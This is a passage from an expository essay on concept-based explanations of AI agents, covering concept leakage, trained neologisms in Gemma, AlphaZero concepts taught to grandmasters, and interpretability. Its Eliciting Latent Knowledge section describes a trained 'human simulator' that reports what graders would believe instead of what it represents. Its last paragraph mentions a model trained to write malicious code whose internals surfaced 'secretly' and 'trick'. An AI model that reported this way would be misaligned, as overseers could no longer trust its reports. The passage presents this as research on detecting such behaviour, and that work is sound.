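The second part of the agent has learned to press E when the value is above 0.95. It now wins every fight, and the concept test is never wrong, since both numbers round to "true". But the user gets the same explanation for two different actions, and it leaves out the direction Link is facing, which determines the action. Correcting the value can also cause mistakes. If Link has his back turned and the user raises the value from 0.92 to 1, the agent presses E to no effect.

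*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the output that graded values contain but true-or-false values don't. If Link faces each of the four directions equally often, E is the right key a quarter of the time. The true-or-false concepts then leave 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the key. The graded value removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.81 bits.

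Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, measured leakage in a case where the concepts should have been useless. They trained a network to judge whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five, using images that included neither, so the correct answer to both questions was always no. A second network received only the first network's confidence that the digit was a four and that it was a five, and had to decide whether the digit was odd or even. It should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The first network's confidence depended on how much each image looked like a four or a five, and this was enough to separate many odd digits from even ones.

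The first network had learned its concepts before training on the odd-or-even task began, so training the two stages separately doesn't prevent leakage.

A second experiment was closer to vocabulary mismatch. There were three independent yes-or-no facts, and the answer was yes if at least two were true. The model had concepts for only two of them. Those two settle the answer when they agree, but otherwise it depends on the third. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, the best possible with that information. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case.) The bottleneck with graded values reached 0.999, so its values for the two concepts also carried information about the third fact. Adding a spare, unnamed value for the missing concept didn't reliably solve the problem, because the network often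 didn't encode the third fact there.

Rounding the values to true or false removes this kind of leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding lowered accuracy to about 50% on data where the concepts were uninformative by design. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even true-or-false values can carry extra information when there are many of them, since ten can form 1,024 combinations. An agent limited to such values might also use "has the key" as a stand-in for a spent sword. The user would see the values the agent acted on, but not why they worked.

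Another remedy is to penalize the extra information during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a component that predicts each graded value from the true concept alone. In the Zelda example, "Ganon is alive" is true in both rows, so this component couldn't predict whether the value was 0.98 or 0.92. Training would therefore push the two values together. The agent would then lose its only information about Link's direction, and its performance should fall towards the strict agent's.

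### Checking for leakage

Leakage often improves performance, so good scores are no evidence against it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) suggests training two simple classifiers to produce the model's final answer, one from the true concepts and one from the values the model assigns to those concepts. If the second classifier does better, the model's values contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

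A low leakage score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with by far the least leakage scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. That design leaked so little because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, which means its concept values don't explain the answer.

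It therefore makes sense to test separately whether the concepts affect the agent's choices. *Prism* (2026) did this for a Go-playing agent that chooses its moves based on a single concept label. Replacing the label with a different one changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. For one concept, replacing the agent's choices with random moves cut its win rate from 100% to 51.8%. These labels influence play, but they stand for clusters that a program found, so a user would still have to work out what each one means.

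### How much the concepts account for

A vocabulary is complete for a task if, once the concepts are known, the rest of the input says nothing more about the right answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, takes this definition from a 2020 paper by Yeh and colleagues and argues that real vocabularies rarely meet it. A completeness score shows how close they come. It can take this form:

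completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

The score is 1 if the concepts recover everything the full model can do and 0 if they are no better than guessing. In one of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, a model with 22 bird concepts and very little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model that could also use other information identified 73.3%. With 200 species, chance is 0.5%, so the completeness of the 22 concepts is roughly 0.65. (This slightly understates it, because some of the first model's mistakes come from misjudging the concepts.)

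For an agent, the "right answer" can be the action it takes. The score then measures how well the concepts predict its choices. Like the fidelity of a policy graph, it doesn't show whether those choices succeed. Because the score is an average, a missing distinction that changes the action in only 1% of states barely affects it, even if those are the states where the agent loses.

### A separate channel for the rest

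If the concepts are incomplete, the designer can give h a second input, called a side channel, that carries whatever else it needs. Koh and colleagues point out that a user can then no longer change a single concept in isolation, because the side channel may carry the same information. If a radiologist deletes a bone spur from the concepts, h may still detect it through the side channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that training can largely prevent this. The model that identified 73.3% of the birds had a side channel of 500 unnamed values in addition to its 22 concepts. During training, the program also replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones and penalized any wrong answer that followed. The penalty favors an h that reads the concepts from their labelled places and uses the side channel only for the rest. This model predicted the concepts almost as well as the model with little leakage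 did, and correcting its concepts improved its answers.

Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species to see whether the two models used the concepts in the same way. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five with the extra penalty but only 2.01 without it. The first figure is close to the 4.45 shared by two low-leakage models from different training runs.

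This is good evidence that a side channel doesn't have to disrupt the concepts, but it doesn't show that the concepts explain the decision. The two models differ in accuracy by 26 percentage points, and the information behind that difference lies largely in 500 unnamed values. Each value may have a small weight, but together they can decide the answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions either. That is true of explaining why a bird belongs to a species. But strict concepts are enough to explain why the model gave its answer, because anyone who has their values and h can reproduce the answer, mistakes included. Users who want to predict or correct an agent need to know why it gave its answer.

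An agent with a separate side channel could at least warn the user when a choice depends on something outside the user's concepts. For each decision, a program could replace the contents of the side channel with those from other states that fit the same description and check whether the action changes. If it does, the explanation could include the warning. With Link next to Ganon, the user would learn that the description leaves out something that affects the action, but not that the missing information is the direction. The warning is only possible if the extra information stays in its own channel, so a side channel is preferable to leakage through the concepts.

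Some agents represent each concept by a list of numbers rather than by fixed values. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) warns that these lists can drift into arbitrary codes. It addresses this by training the agent to reconstruct its observations from the lists. This keeps the lists connected to the agent's surroundings, but it also rewards the agent for storing details that the user has no concept for.

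### State2Explanation

A different approach is to let the agent act on the full state and use concepts to guide its learning. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, do this and also use the concepts to explain the agent's moves to people. They begin by asking what should count as a concept in a task with many steps, and give three criteria:

| A concept should | Good example from chess | Bad example |
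|---|---|---|
| belong to human knowledge of the task | capturing a queen | a higher action value |
| relate to the goal | king safety | a knight on A4 |
| apply to many situations | checkmate | the position of every piece |

These criteria favour explanations of why a move matters, but they don't ensure that the vocabulary is complete. "Link is facing left" is a bare fact, like the knight being on A4, but it can determine whether the next keystroke works.

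The system learns a joint embedding, which places both game situations and written explanations as points in the same space. Each situation includes the current and previous state, and so implicitly the action between them. Training uses pairs of situations and explanations, some that belong together and some that don't, and minimizes the average of

(distance between the two points − y)²

where y is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one. This pulls matching points together and keeps the others about 1 apart. To explain a new move, the system finds the nearest explanation. It was right about 88% of the time in the board game Connect 4 and almost always in Lunar Lander, where a player has to land a spacecraft gently between two flags.

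During training, the agent gets an extra reward whenever the nearest explanation contains a concept, such as blocking an opponent's win. In Connect 4, this let it reach a similar win rate with about 200,000 fewer training samples than an agent that got no extra rewards. A caption in the paper gives the difference as about 200 training steps. In Lunar Lander, it learned about as fast as an agent with an expert's reward function. This result is less impressive because the researchers had taken the concepts from that same reward function.

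They also tested the explanations on people, who played three games, watched an expert agent play with or without explanations, and then played three more. The Connect 4 test had 75 participants in five groups. Those who read the system's explanations improved significantly more than the groups who saw no explanation, saw only the agent's moves, or saw the moves with their estimated values. Explanations written from the correct concepts worked about equally well, so the system's errors did little harm.

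In a Lunar Lander experiment with 105 participants in seven groups, the full explanations didn't help. People improved only when the system both left out concepts that weren't urgent and combined repeated steps, as in "for the next four steps, alternate the left and right engines to reduce tilt". No group saw combined steps without the concepts, so it's unclear how much the concepts contributed.

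The scoring also favours the concept groups. Participants earned points under the reward functions used to train the agents, and in Connect 4 those functions give points for using the concepts that the explanations teach. Someone who learned to block more often would score higher even without winning more games. The study measured how well people played rather than whether they understood the agent. An explanation can be good advice about Connect 4 without being the reason for the agent's move, since the agent doesn't use the concepts to choose its moves.

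### Faithfulness or performance

How much accuracy a designer has to give up depends on how complete the vocabulary is. A faithful explanation did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but with 22 bird concepts it reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points, a loss few people would accept in a system they rely on. Adding concepts can reduce the loss, provided that users understand them.

A strict bottleneck is worth a loss in performance when the main purpose is checking what an agent has learned. In *Pong*, the unrestricted agent's saliency maps looked sensible, whereas the concept agent's decision tree showed that this agent was following the wrong object. If the agent's mistakes would do more harm than an incomplete explanation, a separate side channel is the better choice, as long as users can see when it affects a decision. Graded concepts without a test for leakage are harder to defend, because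 the explanation looks complete and users have no sign that it isn't.

This approach assumes that people can use a faithful explanation. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that builds agents of this kind, calls studies with people the most pressing need. In Delfosse and colleagues' experiments, the researchers provided the guidance themselves, and they already knew the games and what each concept meant. A user looking at a tree of pixel distances might not have noticed the problem with the *Pong* agent.

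## Giving the user new concepts

A planner whose model already names the missing distinction can explain that name to the user, and a program that runs out of candidate reasons can ask the user for another concept. Neither approach helps when the user has never drawn the distinction and has no word for it. In that case, someone has to find the distinction inside the system, name it and teach the user to recognize it.

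Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need such new words, or neologisms, to understand AI systems. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so each has some concepts the other lacks. Their example of a machine's concept comes from 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol and went on to win. The program had presumably recognized a pattern on the board for which people still have no concept.

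Concepts that people and machines seem to share may also differ. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a neural network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept its own name, because the familiar word "sentiment" encourages people to assume that the concept matches their own.

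A new word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to almost everything, so it conveys little. A full account of every calculation in a network is exact but can't be reused, and "AlphaZero will give up material for a better position" is too broad to predict a move. In the Zelda variant, "the sword is charged" is about right because it covers many positions but still determines whether Link can win a fight.

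### Training a word into a language model

A language model first converts each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a word for a new concept, Hewitt and colleagues add one more embedding. They collect prompts that contain the new word, each with a chosen response that fits the concept and a rejected one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new embedding until the model favours the chosen responses, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

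In the length experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Google's model Gemma never kept to the limits on the test prompts with "ensure", but it kept to them much more often with the new word.

In the diversity experiment, researchers taught Gemma a new word meaning "give me a different answer". A stronger model wrote several responses to each prompt, seeing its earlier responses each time. The latest response was used as the chosen example and the one before it as the rejected example. The researchers then tested the word by having Gemma guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within ten tries and over 99% within 40. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. Using the word raised that chance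 substantially.

Both words give the machine a concept that people already have. This is the easier direction, because people can supply the examples and check the results. When a user watches Link, the user is the one who needs a new concept.

Hewitt and colleagues also tried one word in the harder direction. They had Gemma score several of its own responses to each prompt, then trained a word for "good" using the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. When asked for an "extremely good" response in this sense, Gemma gave effusive answers, which it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average. Its responses to requests for an "extremely not good" answer averaged 3.2, and included a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe. Readers of these responses learn something about how Gemma scores, such as that it gives refusals low scores, but they have to work out the word's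 meaning from examples.

### Asking the model what its word means

A model might also explain the new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts into a small version of Gemma and then asked the model what the words meant. Although Gemma had not been trained on any description of the word that produced wrong answers, it wrote that such responses show a complete lack of understanding of the prompt.

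To check a description, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the behaviour it reproduced, a method they call plug-in evaluation. In the table, 0% is Gemma's ordinary behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples. A stronger model produced the long descriptions by condensing Gemma's answers to twelve questions into one instruction.

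| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions work nearly as well as the words, but a description that works on a model can still mislead a person. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers wouldn't take "lack" to mean "brief", so Hewitt and colleagues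 call such words machine-only synonyms.

The score of 127% for wrong answers has a similar problem. The description that earned it tells the model to reply with random words or strings of characters, to refuse, or to misspell things. A model that follows it will give wrong answers, but someone who reads it wouldn't guess that the training examples were simply incorrect. Plug-in evaluation measures how a description affects a model, but an explanation has to help a person predict what the model will do, and only a test with people could measure that.

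The same researchers trained one word for responses to which a stronger model assigns a higher probability, a concept that is hard to picture in advance. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt. When the concept was short responses, the examples did better, at 92% against 74% for the word. A trained word may therefore be most useful for concepts that people can't easily illustrate. But the word for the stronger model's preferences only lets users request such responses, and users still don't know what the responses have in common.

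### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

The fullest attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that would explain why AlphaZero chose one line of play over another.

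They represent a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. Let z⁺ be the activity for a position in the line AlphaZero chose and z⁻ the activity for a position at the same depth in a line it rejected. The direction has to satisfy

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the line

so the concept is at least as strong throughout the chosen line. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Among the directions that qualify, the program picks the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which keeps the number of network units involved low. The researchers searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was clearly stronger, by 75 points on the Elo rating scale, so these positions probably call for something that AlphaZero learned late.

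Many of the directions found this way apply to a single position or repeat a known idea, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether an early version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They used a version that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained this student on positions that exemplify the concept, tested it on new ones, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

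The program then tested the remaining concepts for novelty. It tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the patterns of activity that human games produce in the network, and then from an equal number of patterns from AlphaZero's own games. It kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The test measures novelty indirectly, by comparing games, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could pass as new.

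### Teaching four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest players in the world. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, from which the number of puzzles follows:

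| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

One of the concepts is to provoke a weakness before carrying out a plan. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which works if Black's pawn has advanced but loses otherwise. The grandmaster could see the pawn but hadn't realized that its position would decide the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

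All four players improved, but the total gain was 11 puzzles, from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. If every puzzle were an independent trial of equal difficulty, the p-value would be about 0.04. But the researchers used different puzzles before and after, and they acknowledge that difficulty varied. They also compared the AI student's progress with a baseline that used random positions from AlphaZero's games, but had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied such positions. The players may therefore have learned something general, such as that AlphaZero's answer is seldom the natural move, rather than the particular concepts.

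The scoring may also understate what the grandmasters learned. In their comments on the final puzzles, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. One player, however, found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept.

Schut and colleagues chose champions because the people closest to the edge of current human knowledge are the most likely to grasp concepts beyond it. An ordinary club player might learn nothing from the same puzzles. The grandmasters learned to find moves, which doesn't require being able to state the idea behind them. The study deliberately introduced no new words and relied on the players' talent for spotting patterns. A user who wants to know why an agent acted as it did would usually need the idea itself.

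### Are existing words enough?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that translating the machine's concepts into ordinary language may not be enough and that people need new words. People often extend their knowledge with longer descriptions, and the paper concedes that a description may exist for any concept, but it may be too long to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe that kind of building every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

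Whether the user needs a new concept depends on which words count as existing ones. The Zelda user's seven concepts can't express the sword's charge, but the English sentence "Link hasn't swung his sword yet" would do, and it refers only to something the user can watch for. A phrase from elsewhere in the language is enough to fill many gaps in the vocabulary for one task.

But a combination of concepts is useful only if it is short, and most aren't. Ten true-or-false concepts have 1,024 possible sets of values. A distinction can put each set on either side, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible distinctions. Formulas built from the ten concepts, "and", "or", "not" and a pair of brackets use 15 symbols, so there are at most about 10²⁹⁴ formulas of up to 250 symbols. Almost every distinction therefore needs a longer formula. The distinctions that matter to an agent aren't a random selection,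 though, and many may be simple.

In the language-model experiments, long descriptions did nearly as well as new words, which seems to support the objection. But the researchers created the training examples by asking a model for "short" or "flattering" answers, so a short description was bound to exist.

Chess is a fairer test, and the evidence there is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activity quite accurately, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. Schut and colleagues found that the concept with the provoked pawn had strong links to two familiar ideas, gaining space and recapturing pieces. Yet the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), warns that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying.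 Its rough label for another concept, dynamic manoeuvres that span the whole board, would on its own give a player little help in finding the right move.

So the objection holds when the distinction is a short combination of concepts the user already knows. A description is then better than a new word, because the user can understand it at once. The familiar parts of the chess concepts are easy to name, but a player can't learn from them when to use each concept. A new word wouldn't help with that either, unless the player had a set of examples to learn it from.

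### When people can't check the distinction

In all these experiments, somebody could check the result. A program can count sentences, and AlphaZero's search supplies the answer to each puzzle. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a harder case in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where people need to train a system to report facts that it may represent but they cannot observe.

People can only reward answers they believe are correct, and two different systems would earn this reward. One is a direct translator, which reports what the system itself represents. The other is a human simulator, which reports what people would conclude from the evidence they have.

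Suppose a system learns to answer "is the sword charged?" in the Zelda variant. The people who grade its answers see only the screen and infer the charge from whether Link has swung. During training, every swing happens on screen, so the graders are always right, and a direct translator and a human simulator would both get full marks. Later, Link swings off screen. The direct translator answers that the sword is spent, while the human simulator answers that it is charged, which the graders would wrongly mark as correct.

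Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that this ambiguity is general. Their result concerns training methods that judge a system only by its behaviour and have no preference among systems that behave equally well. If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such a method may produce the simulator. Mistakes during training make things worse, provided that the system can learn to predict them. Here are the scores for 1,000 questions in a constructed case where the direct translator always knows the truth:

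| Graders during training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on 50 questions, in a predictable way | 950 | 1,000 |

In the second row, training favours the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that with learnable mistakes of this kind, every system that is optimal under the training objective is a simulator. With perfect graders, the theorem establishes that there is a risk, but not how likely it is.

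Their proof assumes that people and the system have the same set of variables. The problem can therefore arise even when both sides have the word "charged" and agree on what it means. If the system represents nothing that corresponds to the user's word, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be, and Friedl and colleagues leave that question open. A user who learns a new word from the system's own answers is even worse off, because if they have no other way to tell when a sword is "charged", they can't discover that the system applies the word to whatever people would believe is charged.

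### Proposed replies

The simplest remedy is to let people observe more. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, developers can build better instruments, and graders who saw every swing would settle the question about the sword. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that all the facts of interest will ever be observable, and their theorem requires only one kind of situation in which the graders go wrong.

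*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) proposes training a language model under graders of varying quality and telling the model how good each grader is. The training is meant to teach the model how approved answers change as graders improve, so that it can continue the trend when users ask for the answers an ideal grader would approve. But nobody can supply training examples from an ideal grader. A model that extrapolates to the truth and one that stops at the best human judgement could behave identically in training, so the original ambiguity may return when users ask for the ideal grader's answers.

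Another proposal is to build systems that are honest by design, such as the "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues, which is meant to have no goals of its own. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems without goals, since a system that only answers questions can still learn to predict its graders.

Methods that examine a system's internal activity fall outside the theorem because they don't rely on behaviour alone. In 2022, Burns and colleagues found, without using labels, directions in language models' activity that track whether statements are true. This is some evidence that models represent facts before they reliably report them. But a human simulator also has to represent what people believe, and a search without labels might find that representation instead. Researchers can tell the two apart only where people are mistaken, and in those cases they need another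 source for the right answer. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues offered no solution and still listed practical methods of this kind as future work.

### How much a model can put into words

Asking a model what it represents would be a good start if most of it were ready to be put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), examines this. It measures how a small change in a model's internal activity affects its chance of producing each word, now or later in the text, and averages the effect over 1,000 prompts. This gives every word in the model's vocabulary a direction in that activity, and the strongest directions at any moment show which words the model is disposed to produce.

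Only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time. The directions describe only part of the model's activity, and most of the features it represents lie outside that part. When that part is suppressed, the model can still write fluently and take in its input, but it does poorly at more complex reasoning. The words are therefore closely connected to how the model reasons.

This doesn't measure how much of the model's activity people could describe. For example, people can easily describe a feature that records the number of characters in a line, whether or not the model is disposed to mention it. The method also misses concepts that take more than one token (a word or part of a word) to express, though the researchers have extended it to some of these. And because it labels each direction by its effect on the model's output, its labels could include words like "lack", which affect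 machines and people differently.

The method can still reveal things that a model's answers leave out. In a model trained to write malicious code, it brought up the words "secretly" and "trick". But if it brought up "charged" while a model watched Link's game, the word could reflect either the model's own estimate of the sword or its prediction of what a viewer would think. A researcher could test which by having Link swing off screen and seeing whether the word changes.
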